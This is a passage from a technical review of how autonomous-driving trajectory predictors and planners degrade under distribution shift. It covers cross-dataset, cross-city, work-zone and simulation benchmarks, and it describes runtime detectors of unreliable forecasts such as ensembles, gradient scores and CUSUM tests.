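Each column compares forecasts for the same scenes. On Waymo scenes, training on Argoverse 2 instead of Waymo data more than doubled the error, and training on nuScenes nearly quadrupled it. The miss rate, with a limit of 2 metres, rose from 22% to 59% with Argoverse 2 and 71% with nuScenes. On nuScenes scenes, training on Waymo data instead of nuScenes raised the error by only 8%.

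The amount of training data explains some of this, so Feng and colleagues also trained AutoBot on 30,000 samples from each dataset. On Waymo scenes, its Brier-FDE, which also penalises low confidence, was still 5.07 after training on Argoverse 2, compared with 3.22 after training on Waymo. They attribute Waymo's advantage partly to variety, since it has about twice as many turns as the other two datasets. AutoBot lost less accuracy for pedestrians than for vehicles. On Waymo scenes, training on Argoverse 2 raised its minFDE by 37% for pedestrians but more than doubled it for vehicles.

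Datasets also differ in how their makers collect and label them, which could inflate the losses. To limit this, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from one city at a time, all from the nuPlan dataset. For Pittsburgh, the Brier-FDE was 2.4 with local training data, 4.1 with data from Boston and 4.9 with data from Singapore. For Boston, it was 2.2 with local data, 2.7 with data from Pittsburgh and 3.5 with data from Singapore. Singapore's left-hand traffic probably explains some of the loss, but it can't explain all of it, because the predictor trained on Boston data did worse in Pittsburgh than in Singapore (4.1 against 3.4).

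Training on all three datasets together reduced MTR's error on nuScenes by 22% and left its error on Waymo scenes unchanged. The gains on nuScenes were largest for rare manoeuvres. The Brier-FDE fell from 8.13 to 2.98 for right U-turns, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 for straight driving. Feng and colleagues also grouped scenes by how badly a Kalman filter, which here extends recent motion, predicts them. In the hardest group, the Brier-FDE fell only from 4.25 to 4.20.

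Adding the new data later is less effective. Training a Waymo-trained AutoBot further on Argoverse 2 improved its Brier-FDE by 0.92 on Argoverse 2 but worsened it by 0.52 on Waymo scenes. Training AutoBot first on 30,000 computer-generated scenarios left its error on nuScenes practically the same.

Weather can also affect accuracy. Rain may change how early a driver brakes without changing the map or the car's recent track. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) includes a dataset of driving from Yandex's self-driving cars, with training and test data that together cover six locations in Russia, Israel and the United States. The test data adds two cities absent from the training data, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, as well as rain, sleet and snow. An overall drop in accuracy could therefore come from the cities or the weather, but researchers can split the data differently to separate the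 two effects.

Malinin and colleagues caution that a predictor can forecast well in an unfamiliar scene and badly in a familiar one, so they score accuracy and uncertainty together. They replace the predictor's forecasts with the true paths, starting with the least certain, and measure how quickly the total error falls. It falls fastest if the predictor was least certain about its worst forecasts. Recognising the shift itself is difficult on this dataset. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) report in *Forecasting the Past* a detection score of 71.0% for their method and 56.8% for the best earlier one, where guessing would score 50%.

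### Familiar parts in new combinations

A scene can combine familiar conditions in a way the predictor never saw in training. For example, a predictor may have trained on many cars approaching stop signs and many cars with a cyclist close beside them, but never on both together. In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) tested this with about 500,000 trajectories from the Waymo dataset. They sorted the trajectories into 11 types by the road user's own situation (such as its speed, lane and nearby signs) and 11 types by the traffic around it. They then held back certain combinations of the two and trained a small MTR model, with about 2.5 million parameters, on the rest.

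When both types were familiar but their combination was new, minFDE rose by 7.8%, from 4.63 to 4.99 metres. When at least one type was missing from training, it rose by 19.0%, from 4.33 to 5.15 metres. By the Kalman filter measure, both test sets were about 20% harder than the familiar scenes, so differences in difficulty don't easily explain why minFDE rose more than twice as much for missing types as for new combinations. The average loss over three error measures was 5.0% for new combinations and 14.7% for missing types.

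Stoler and colleagues then added a set of small sub-networks whose influence depends on the type of scene, and trained the model to estimate how difficult each scene is. They report that these changes cut the average losses to 2.8% and 11.5%, but they calculated those losses by comparing the new model's errors in unseen scenes with the original model's errors in familiar ones. Measured against its own error in familiar scenes, the new model's minFDE still rises by 9.8% for new combinations and 17.1% for missing types. The new model forecasts better than the original in both familiar and unseen scenes, but for new combinations the gap between familiar and unseen scenes is wider than it was for the original.

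### Road users that should not matter

The masking test in ControlledShifts uses labels from an earlier benchmark, CausalAgents. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, had five people review each 20-second Waymo scene and mark every road user who might influence the recording vehicle's driving. The reviewers were told to mark a road user when in doubt, and one reviewer's mark was enough to count it as relevant. On average, only 13% of the road users in a scene were relevant. The researchers deleted all the others and had each predictor forecast the recording vehicle's path again. They compared each scene with itself, so differences in difficulty between scenes cannot distort the result.

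The deletions raised the average error along the path (minADE) by only 2% to 8%, depending on the model, but the average size of the change in a single scene was 25% to 38% of the original error. The two figures differ because many forecasts improved. For one predictor, MultiPath++, the error fell in 43% of scenes. If the error grows by 30 centimetres in one scene and shrinks by 20 in another, the average error rises by 5 centimetres, although the average size of the change is 25. In most scenes the error changed by no more than 10 centimetres, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, sometimes by as much as 8 metres. In one scene, the predictor's forecasts no longer included the right turn that the vehicle made.

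The predictors responded more to relevant road users than to irrelevant ones. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by an average of about 15 centimetres, while deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones changed it by 5 centimetres. Deleting all the irrelevant ones, who are far more numerous, changed it by 13 centimetres.

One possible reason is causal confusion. A model may, for instance, have learned to rely on the number of cars in a distant car park. Roelofs and colleagues also found forecasts that did not follow the road layout once the other vehicles were removed, which suggests that the model had been inferring the road's path from traffic instead of the map. Another possible reason is that nearly empty scenes were rare in training. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced the average change for one version of MultiPath++ from 23 to 18 centimetres and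 lowered its error on the original scenes by 9%. More training data also made the forecasts less sensitive to the deletions.

These results suggest that masking accounts for less of the 21% rise in ControlledShifts than it first appears to. But the two tests are not directly comparable, because ControlledShifts uses only the scenes with the highest number of irrelevant road users, and Roelofs and colleagues found that removing a larger share of them has a larger effect.

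### Altered roads and hostile tracks

In 2022, several research groups looked for failures in motion predictors by altering recorded scenes. In *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Works, But Not Everywhere*, Mohammadhossein Bahari and colleagues changed the shape of the road, and leading predictors often forecast paths that left the road. Other groups made small changes to a vehicle's recent track, chosen to make the forecast as wrong as possible. In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) write that such attacks show that leading predictors often lack basic social awareness and collision avoidance.

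These tests show that a predictor can fail, but they don't measure how often a vehicle would meet such a scene on the road. Navarro and colleagues add that the altered behaviour may be unrealistic, so a large error may not indicate a real weakness. This is one reason SafeShift and ControlledShifts instead test predictors on real recordings held out from training.

The tests have changed more than the predictors being tested. MTR, for example, won Waymo's prediction challenge in 2022 and was still one of the four main models in ControlledShifts in 2026. Larger and more varied training data has made predictors of that generation more accurate in unfamiliar scenes, and deleting road users during training has made them less sensitive to irrelevant traffic. Neither SafeShift nor ControlledShifts repeats the 2022 alterations, so it is unclear whether predictors trained in these ways would stay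 accurate under those alterations.

### What displacement error cannot show

Displacement error measures how far a forecast is from the truth, but not whether the error matters. Suppose the waiting car at the junction creeps forward and stops with its front 1 metre inside the ego vehicle's lane. One forecast puts it 2 metres too far back, clear of the lane, and another puts it 2 metres too far forward, blocking more of the lane. Both have a final error of 2 metres, but only the first would make the ego vehicle more likely to drive on.

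SafeShift found a large difference between error and risk in a test with about 170,000 Waymo scenarios. Stoler and colleagues gave each scenario a risk score that also accounted for what would have happened if a road user had carried on at the same speed, as a distracted driver might. A scenario could therefore score highly even if someone braked early and avoided a conflict. The team held out the riskiest 20% and trained MTR on the rest.

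MTR's collision rate rose from 0.044 in the familiar scenes to 0.100 in the held-out scenes, although its final error (minFDE) was 1.59 metres in both. The collision rate is the average number of other road users whose recorded path a forecast runs into. Part of the increase reflects tighter traffic, since the rate for the recorded paths also rose, from 0.005 to 0.017. After subtracting those figures, MTR's rate still roughly doubled.

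Reducing these collisions made the forecasts less accurate. Stoler and colleagues gave risky scenes more weight in training and rewarded the model for favouring candidate forecasts that avoided collisions. This cut MTR's collision rate in the held-out scenes by 14% but raised its final displacement error by 20%, to 1.91 metres. A developer who chose between the two versions by displacement error would pick the one with more collisions.

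ControlledShifts shows the same pattern less strongly. In its safety-relevant scenes, the mean minFDE rose by 11%, while forecasts came within 0.25 metres of another road user's recorded path 26% more often. SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR all did worse than the baseline on this collision measure, although their final errors were less than half the baseline's.

However, we cannot tell from these tests whether a collision in a forecast would lead to a crash, because that depends on how the planner uses the forecast, and the tests do not include a planner. If a predictor wrongly forecasts that a car will cut across another vehicle's path, the ego vehicle may brake early and lose only a little time, but if the predictor wrongly forecasts that the car will stay clear, the ego vehicle may not brake at all.

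## How do learned planners drive when conditions differ from training?

A wrong forecast leads to a crash when it delays the ego vehicle's response by more time than the vehicle has to spare. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when an oncoming car turns across its lane 25 metres ahead and stops there. If the ego vehicle immediately brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres, 6.25 metres short of the car. But if the predictor continues for another 0.8 seconds to forecast a clear lane, the ego vehicle travels 12 metres before it brakes. With 13 metres left, it hits the car at √(15² − 2 × 6 × 13), or about 8.3 m/s (30 km/h).

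At this speed, the spare 6.25 metres last about 0.4 seconds. A shorter delay doesn't change the outcome, but a delay of 0.5 seconds causes an impact at 3.9 m/s. With a gap of 35 metres, the 0.8-second delay would have been harmless. Whether the same forecast error causes a crash therefore depends on the gap, the speed and how the planner uses the forecast. Researchers have to let a planner drive to find out how safe it is, and they mostly do this in closed-loop simulation.

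### Does lower forecast error mean better driving?

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, connected eight predictors to two planners and ran each combination in 50 simulated scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The predictors ranged from simple extrapolation to neural networks. They scored the driving on safety, speed and smoothness, and found no significant relation between that score and a predictor's average error on recordings. When they measured the error during the simulated drives, lower error went with better driving for both planners.

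In a recording, other road users respond to the recorded driver, but in an interactive simulation they respond to the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle drives a little differently with each predictor, so each predictor has a different set of situations to forecast. Tran and colleagues attribute 77% of the mismatch between prediction error on recordings and driving performance to this effect with the simpler planner, and 70% with the more sophisticated one. The explanations for the mismatch overlap, because scoring the best of several candidate paths instead of a single path also closed 70% of the gap with the simpler planner. The correlations are also based on only eight predictors.

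The predictor's speed also mattered, because the sophisticated planner needs many forecasts for each decision and a slow predictor leaves it less time to search for a good plan. Running in real time, the planner scored 0.753 with forecasts that assume constant speed and 0.637 with LaneGCN, a neural network that uses the map. With 30 times as much computing time, its score with LaneGCN rose to 0.742, but the best result, 0.779, came from assuming constant acceleration.

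In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with newer predictors, including MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, in 50 nuPlan scenes where the ego vehicle's path conflicted with another road user's. One planner uses only the most probable forecast for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepares separate plans for several forecasts but keeps them identical at first so it can delay choosing between them.

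The choice of planner affected the driving score more than the choice of predictor. On a scale from 0 to 1, switching to the contingency planner raised the score by at least 0.12 for every learned predictor, while the learned predictors differed by at most 0.06 with that planner. A version of MTR with 86% fewer parameters scored highest among them, at 0.850, although Wayformer's forecasts were more accurate. When Bouzidi and colleagues gave both planners the true future paths of everyone nearby, the single-forecast planner still caused collisions in 12% of scenes, compared with 2% for the contingency planner. Better forecasts alone would therefore not have prevented those crashes. With the contingency planner, the learned predictors' collision rates ranged from 2% to 8%, but that is a difference of only three scenes, too few to rank the predictors.

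AutoBot performed worst with the single-forecast planner, probably because its most probable forecast kept switching between candidates, so the planner repeatedly changed course. But Tran and colleagues found little connection between this kind of instability and driving performance, so how much it matters seems to depend on the planner.

Wayformer's final error was 1.07 metres on scenes from the datasets it trained on. The error rose 15% to 1.23 metres on recordings from nuPlan, a new dataset, and another 59% to 1.95 metres during the interactive simulated drives. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the second rise mainly to harder scenes, though they think the ego vehicle's driving may have contributed. Some newer papers report collision rates alongside displacement errors. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) gives both for every half-second of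 a six-second drive.

### Five planners in new cities

Ordinary nuPlan scenes reveal little about planners' weaknesses, since most good planners score around 90 out of 100 on them. *CaRL* (2025) notes that rule-based and search-based planners used to beat purely learned ones on nuPlan. Zhang and colleagues later reported that their reinforcement-learning planner beat both rule-based and imitation planners, but it also uses hand-written measures of safety, comfort and progress to choose its final path.

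*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced a harder benchmark, interPlan. Accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians are too rare to collect from recordings in useful numbers, and staging them on real roads is expensive and ethically questionable. The benchmark therefore adds them to existing nuPlan scenes, along with construction zones, dense motorway merges and parked vehicles to overtake. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) used interPlan's configuration files to build another set of rare scenes without changing the simulator. Canevaro and colleagues consider interPlan's 80 hand-made cases too few for a thorough comparison.

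Their own benchmark, Shift & Drift, has 1,182 scenarios made from drone recordings: 490 in Sindelfingen, 206 in Stuttgart, 205 in Munich, 101 in Berlin and 180 in San Francisco. Filming from above captures road users who would be hidden from a recording car. In each scenario, the planner takes the place of one recorded car for 15 seconds. An at-fault collision reduces the scenario's score to zero. Otherwise, the score combines progress, comfort, speed and the time left before a possible collision. The table gives the results when other road users repeat their recorded movements.

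| Planner | Type | Ordinary nuPlan scenes | New cities | Munich only | At-fault collisions, new cities | Progress compared with recorded driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 57.6 | 10.8% | 83% |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.8 | 48.1 | 57.0 | 10.8% | 50% |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 21.5 | 21.1% | 49% |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 45.6 | 11.0% | 39% |
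| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 14.0% | 36% |

In Canevaro and colleagues' results, PLUTO scored 11.9 in Sindelfingen, 87% below its nuPlan score. They describe the losses as reaching 76%, but that figure is the Diffusion Planner's smaller drop in Munich.

CaRL's score fell the least, but it collided as often as PDM-Closed. It scored higher mostly because it made more progress. In a third of the scenarios, PDM-Closed covered less than a fifth of the recorded driver's distance. When other vehicles could react to the ego vehicle, CaRL still had the highest score, at 70.3, but it caused collisions in 15.6% of scenarios, compared with 9.9% for PDM-Closed.

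CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed also depends on the mix of cities. Sindelfingen supplies 41% of the scenarios, and PDM-Closed did especially badly there, scoring 27.2 against CaRL's 73.5. In Munich the two scored about the same. If every city counted equally, CaRL's lead would shrink from 24.5 points to about 17.5.

CaRL may have succeeded partly because its training rewarded much the same things that the benchmark measures. This can't be the whole explanation because, as Canevaro and colleagues point out, PDM-Closed also aims at those goals and still did badly. CaRL's training also included recovery from its own mistakes and both replayed and reactive traffic, which may also have helped. The benchmark includes only one reinforcement-learning planner, and the benchmark's developers say they can't yet separate these influences.

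The tests in the new cities also used looser scoring limits than nuPlan. The minimum time to a possible collision fell from 1 second to 0.5, and a vehicle could stray 3 metres outside the drivable area, instead of 0.3, before the benchmark counted a violation. Under the original limits, the recorded human drivers scored only about 65, because the rules penalised ordinary manoeuvres in crowded streets. Under the new limits they scored 90.7. The change is reasonable, but it made the test more lenient than the one behind the planners' nuPlan scores. Under the same limits, the planners' scores would probably have fallen further.

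### Disturbed steering and braking

The noise test in Shift & Drift comes in two versions. In one, each random error in the acceleration and steering commands is independent of the last, like jitter. In the other, errors drift according to

x_next = x − 2xΔt + σ√Δt · ε

where x is the current error, Δt the time step, σ the strength of the noise and ε a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second term pulls the error back towards zero and the third pushes it in a random direction. A deviation typically lasts about half a second, as it might in a gusty crosswind.

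On ordinary nuPlan scenes, strong jitter cut the Diffusion Planner's score from 89.9 to 63.4, and strong drift cut it to 52.9. Drift did more damage even though its errors were about half as large, with a long-run spread of about σ/2 under the formula, compared with σ for jitter. A planner can partly correct a brief disturbance at the next step, but a sustained one carries the vehicle into positions that imitation training covers poorly, where the planner's errors can compound. In one example, the Diffusion Planner drifted out of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic. Training the imitation planners on some deliberately disturbed positions was evidently not enough to prevent such failures.

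Under strong drift, PlanTF's score fell from 84.3 to 42.7 and PDM-Closed's from 92.8 to 70.5, while CaRL's fell only from 93.9 to 87.1. In the new cities, the same noise lowered the Diffusion Planner's score by a further 7.5 points, compared with 37 on nuPlan. The planner had already failed many of the new-city scenarios without noise, and a score of zero can't fall further, so the smaller drop doesn't mean it is more robust there.

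### Familiar routes with one change

Shift & Drift changes several things at once, so it cannot show which one caused a failure. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) changes one thing at a time, using 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA event and the other an altered version that the models have never seen. Seven learned models each drove every route three times.

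| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −32% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −31% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −20% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −12% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −20% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24% |

The average relative fall is 22.8%, or 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 had the largest relative fall, although the simulator gives it the exact position of every object. Its failures must therefore come from how it plans, not from poor perception.

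Gerstenecker and colleagues measured how much each type of change lowered the four strongest models' scores, which combine success with driving quality. Scores fell by an average of 54% when the models had rarely or never seen the right response in training. They fell by 34% when the models had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, but only by 7% when the models had to slow down for something that looked unusual. Irrelevant objects beside the road caused little trouble, though PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox that wasn't in its way.

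On one set of routes, lorries, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car should stop and wait. PlanT 2.0's score fell by 70% on these routes, and TransFuser++'s fell by 27%. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed. When the road was blocked by a wall, usually one printed with a picture of a road, all four models' scores fell from nearly perfect to zero.

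Some models relied on particular objects to handle roadworks. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were removed, even though the large warning sign was still there. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 when the main warning sign was removed. Both seem to have learned that certain objects mean "change lanes" without learning to check whether the lane is free, a form of causal confusion. A similar shortcut affected responses to other vehicles. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo had noticeably more collisions when an ordinary car, rather than the familiar emergency vehicle, took the ego vehicle's right of way.

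The benchmark also includes a rule-based planner, whose success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%. It is used to check that the routes are solvable, and its results confirm that they are. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new events, and it gets exact information from the simulator, so the small drop isn't evidence that rules cope better with unexpected events.

### Work zones

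In work zones, cones and barriers can direct traffic across the lane markings that a planner normally follows. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) reconstructed work zones from dashcam videos and tested planners on 2,201 of them in 17 US cities. They chose work zones partly because commercial automated vehicles still have trouble with them. The planners had been trained on nuPlan. They received the objects' reconstructed positions, so this test also does not measure perception.

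| Planner | Type | Score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLUTO with rules | Hybrid | 57.5 | 4.7% |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 53.0 | 2.2% |
| PLUTO without rules | Imitation | 32.7 | 10.5% |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 24.0 | 51.8% |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 17.7 | 4.3% |

The clearest comparison is between the two versions of PLUTO, which use the same learned planner. Adding the rule-based layer raised its score by 25 points and more than halved its collisions. The purely learned planners failed in different ways. The Diffusion Planner drove aggressively and collided in half the scenes, while PlanTF barely moved, which was the main reason it had few collisions.

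Removing all moving traffic raised the Diffusion Planner's score only to 32.2 and PDM-Closed's only to 56.4, while PLUTO without rules did slightly worse, so the layout of the work zone was evidently the main difficulty. Ghosh and colleagues count only the lanes that the recorded driver used as drivable, so a planner loses points for following the normal lane into a closed section. When they allowed every mapped lane, the hybrid's score rose from 57.5 to 68.8, which suggests that it often kept to a lane centre when it should have moved over; PDM-Closed can't change lanes.

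The learned planners do poorly partly because they were trained on too few examples of work zones. When Ghosh and colleagues trained PlanTF on work zones from one city, its score across all 17 cities improved. Training it on work zones from every city raised its score to that of Diffusion Planner without work-zone training, which is still less than half of PDM-Closed's score.

### Rules or reinforcement learning?

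In all three benchmarks, planners trained mainly by imitation were fragile. The results seem to differ on what works better, with reinforcement learning doing better in Shift & Drift and rule-based and hybrid planners doing better in the work-zone tests.

Much of this disagreement arises because the teams tested different planners. Ghosh and colleagues did not include CaRL or any other reinforcement-learning planner, so their results cannot show that rule-based planners outperform reinforcement-learning ones. The planners tested in both studies rank in mostly the same order. PDM-Closed scored about 50 in both, well ahead of PlanTF and the Diffusion Planner. Fail2Drive doesn't help settle the question, because CaRL was not among its seven models and its only rule-based planner had been adapted to the test.

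PLUTO with its rule-based layer came first in the work zones but fourth of five in the new cities when other road users repeated their recorded movements. When the other vehicles could react, its score rose from 36.7 to 63.0 and it came second. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that reactive vehicles may leave it more room than the recorded human drivers did. If so, the value of adding rules depends partly on how much room other vehicles leave.

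Which planner is better also depends on whether collisions or lack of progress matter more. PDM-Closed tends to fail by stopping or barely moving, which keeps its collision rate low but would make it work poorly as a taxi and could leave it blocking traffic. CaRL keeps going in far more of these scenes but collides more often when traffic reacts. Running CaRL on the reconstructed work zones would be the most direct way to compare the two approaches, especially if collisions and progress were reported separately.

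### Vision-language planners

Some newer planners build on vision-language models, which developers train on large collections of images and text and then adapt to driving. Developers hope the model's general knowledge will let it recognise a crocodile or a hay bale even if its driving data contains neither.

Fail2Drive gives limited support for this. SimLingo, which builds on such a model, had the second-largest fall in success of the seven models. Orion, which also uses a language model, had the smallest fall, but it succeeded on only 52% of the familiar routes. SimLingo did particularly badly behind pedestrians walking in its lane, colliding in 87% of cases. It can describe its driving in words, and on these routes it often described following a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

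The language-trained model coped better than others with some changes. When Gerstenecker and colleagues altered the layout of roadworks, its score fell from 76 to 56, while TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0 each dropped to zero in one of the altered versions. Two models are too few to show whether the language training made the difference.

In *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language planner trained in Boston. Its average path error rose from 0.15 metres in Boston to 1.13 metres in Singapore, an increase of 653%. The percentage is so large partly because the Boston error was tiny, and Singapore's left-hand traffic makes the switch from Boston unusually hard. The test was open-loop, so it doesn't show how much worse the planner would drive.

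To find where the error arose, researchers ran each planner on similar scenes from Boston and Singapore, replacing part of its internal activity in the Singapore scene with the corresponding activity from Boston. In all three models, the parts that process images mattered most in the earliest layers. In two of them, the parts that process text became more important in the middle layers. Despite their general training on images and text, these planners evidently still depended on the city where they were trained to drive.

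### How far simulation carries over to roads

Researchers choose rare or difficult scenes for these tests, so the scores are not crash rates for ordinary driving. The planners tested are research models trained on public data or in simulation. Commercial fleets use much larger private datasets and additional safety systems, and outsiders can't run the fleets' software on these benchmarks.

Simulated traffic adds its own errors. Cars that replay a recording don't brake for the ego vehicle, which can produce collisions a real driver would have avoided. Reactive cars do brake, but the simple model controlling them follows the lane centre and can't negotiate who goes first. When Canevaro and colleagues replayed the recorded human drivers among reactive cars, the simulator counted at-fault collisions in about 22% of scenarios, although the real drives had none. The replayed drivers couldn't adjust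 when the other cars left their recorded paths.

A planner's score can also worsen without its driving becoming more dangerous. On the Fail2Drive routes with partly covered stop signs, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33%. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far before the line, which CARLA penalises.

Other features of the tests make driving look easier than it is. Shift & Drift and the work-zone tests give planners object positions directly, whereas a vehicle on the road may detect a cone late or not at all. The dashcam videos show only daytime driving in good weather. Ghosh and colleagues kept only the 2,201 of 4,244 reconstructed scenes in which the recorded driver scored above 90 in the simulator. This filter removes faulty reconstructions but can also remove real scenes in which a careful driver had to brake hard or narrowly avoided a collision.

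Unrealistic traffic affects the paired routes in Fail2Drive less, because both routes in a pair share it. The pairs give good evidence that removing a few cones can disrupt a planner's behaviour. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in simulation is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. Ghosh and colleagues say it is still unknown whether differences between planners on their benchmark predict differences on real roads. Finding out would require running the same planners on matched scenes in simulation and on the road, which none of these studies did.

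## Can the vehicle tell when its predictions are unreliable?

A vehicle can only respond to a wrong forecast in time if its software detects the problem. Developers can add a runtime monitor, software that checks a model in use and raises an alarm when its output looks unreliable. Some monitors check whether the current scene looks unfamiliar, while others compare recent forecasts with what road users then did. The better monitors perform well above chance in tests, but at settings that catch most distribution shifts they also raise many false alarms. A monitor that relies on forecast errors will usually react too late to a single sudden event.

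### Disagreement within an ensemble

A predictor's probabilities are a poor guide to its reliability, because they may stay high in an unfamiliar scene. An alternative is to train several models on different random samples of the same recordings and check whether their predictions agree. The models tend to make similar predictions in familiar scenes, where the training data constrains them, but may diverge in a scene unlike any recording.

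Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied this idea to an imitation planner. Each model k in the ensemble gives a plan y in scene x a likelihood q_k(y | x), which is higher the more the plan resembles what the human expert would do. The disagreement score is the variance of the logarithms across the models:

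u(y) = Var_k [log q_k(y | x)]

If three models give log-likelihoods of −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1, the variance is about 0.007, whereas values of −1, −2 and −6 have a variance of about 4.7. The monitor raises an alarm when the variance exceeds a threshold. Engineers set this threshold on separate data to reach a chosen rate of missed failures.

To test the method, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. The models learned from demonstrations in one simulated town, then drove through roundabouts, over hills and around turns at unusual angles, none of which appeared in training. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and checked the score four seconds before the crash. The ensemble's variance gave a useful warning, but the likelihood from a single model did not.

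A planner can also use the disagreement to choose its path, scoring each plan by the lowest likelihood that any of the models gives it. In roundabouts, this raised the success rate from 20% with a single model to 42%. Since the planner still failed most of the time, Filos and colleagues also suggest asking the human driver to take over when the variance is high.

Ensembles did much worse on real recordings. De Vita and colleagues list results for two five-model ensembles of this kind on Shifts, the Yandex dataset with new cities and weather. The metric is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen shifted scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The ensembles reached 52.1% and 50.9%, slightly below the single-model versions.

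The two tests measure different things, which may explain part of the gap. Filos and colleagues looked at scenes that ended in a crash, whereas a Shifts scene counts as shifted if the city or weather is new, even if everyone drives as usual. The models in an ensemble can also share a mistake. In the city where drivers turn through small gaps, all five models would have learned from the same recordings that waiting cars mostly keep waiting, so their predictions would match even when a car turned.

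### Forecasting the past

De Vita and colleagues' own detector works with a single predictor and needs only the movement that the vehicle has already observed. It has four steps:

1. Split a road user's recent track into an earlier and a later half, and stretch each to the length that the predictor normally handles.
2. Feed the earlier half into the predictor's existing encoder, the part that converts tracks and map into internal values. The encoder stays unchanged.
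3. Use an additional network, the decoder, to forecast the later half.
4. Measure the forecast's error, then calculate how sensitive that error is to the values entering the decoder's last layer. The size of this gradient is the score.

This is the method that scored 71% on Shifts. It relies on the gradient, since the forecast error alone scored only 51.0%. For a second test, De Vita and colleagues removed right turns, left turns or fast drives from the training part of Argoverse, another set of recordings, and checked whether the detector flagged them. It scored 71.3%, 70.3% and 79.2%, against 61.0%, 55.2% and 70.8% for the best alternative in each case. However, the unfamiliar tracks often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the pattern on Shifts, and the results varied more between runs. The team suspects that training had not settled after losing so much data.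 A developer can't set an alarm threshold without knowing whether unfamiliar tracks will have larger or smaller gradients.

The detector did best in a simple driving simulator, where it monitored a planner trained by reinforcement learning. It learned from 10,000 safe runs, then scored 1,000 safe runs and 1,000 that ended in a collision. For the collisions, it used the situation one second before impact. The AUROC was 99.9% for merging, 96.1% at intersections and 95.8% in roundabouts. At intersections, a general-purpose anomaly detector reached only 67.9%.

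One second of warning helps but may not prevent the crash. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s that starts braking at 6 m/s² when it is 15 metres from a stationary car still hits it at √(15² − 2 × 6 × 15), or 6.7 m/s. The waiting car at the junction is also a hard case for this detector because it stood still in both halves of its recent track, so the score is probably a poor guide to whether it is about to turn.

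### Adding up forecast errors

Once the period covered by a forecast has passed, the vehicle can compare the forecast with where the road user actually went. A single large error may be chance. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore use a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which adds up evidence over successive errors. In its simplest form, each new error updates a running total S:

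S becomes the larger of 0 and S + error − normal mean − allowance

The normal mean is the average error in familiar driving, and the allowance stops small fluctuations from building up. Because S can't fall below zero, a long run of good forecasts doesn't hide a later shift. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold.

Suppose the normal mean is 0.5 metres, the allowance 0.25 metres and the threshold 2. S starts at zero, and conditions change just before the third reading.

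| Reading | Error (m) | Error − 0.75 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | +0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.6 | +0.85 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.5 | +0.75 | 2.25 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the fifth reading, the third after the shift. With a threshold of 4 and further errors of 1.5 metres, it would come at the eighth.

Guo and colleagues' version replaces the subtraction with log(g(error) / f(error)), where f is the distribution of errors in familiar driving and g is the distribution after the shift. If both are bell curves of the same width, this equals the simple formula multiplied by a constant, with an allowance of half the shift (0.25 metres for a shift of 0.5 metres). If g is unknown, engineers can assume that the errors have grown by some minimum amount. This guess should be low, because in one test with a true shift of 2.5, the method detected the change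 with an assumed shift of 1 but missed it with 5 or 10.

The monitor was tested on three datasets: ApolloScape (dense city traffic), NGSIM (motorways) and nuScenes. On ApolloScape, the average detection delay was 3 readings when the monitor was given both distributions in full, and 8 when it was given only their means and variances. Two standard statistical tests with the same average time to a false alarm took 15 and 50 readings.

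### Separate thresholds for easy and difficult traffic

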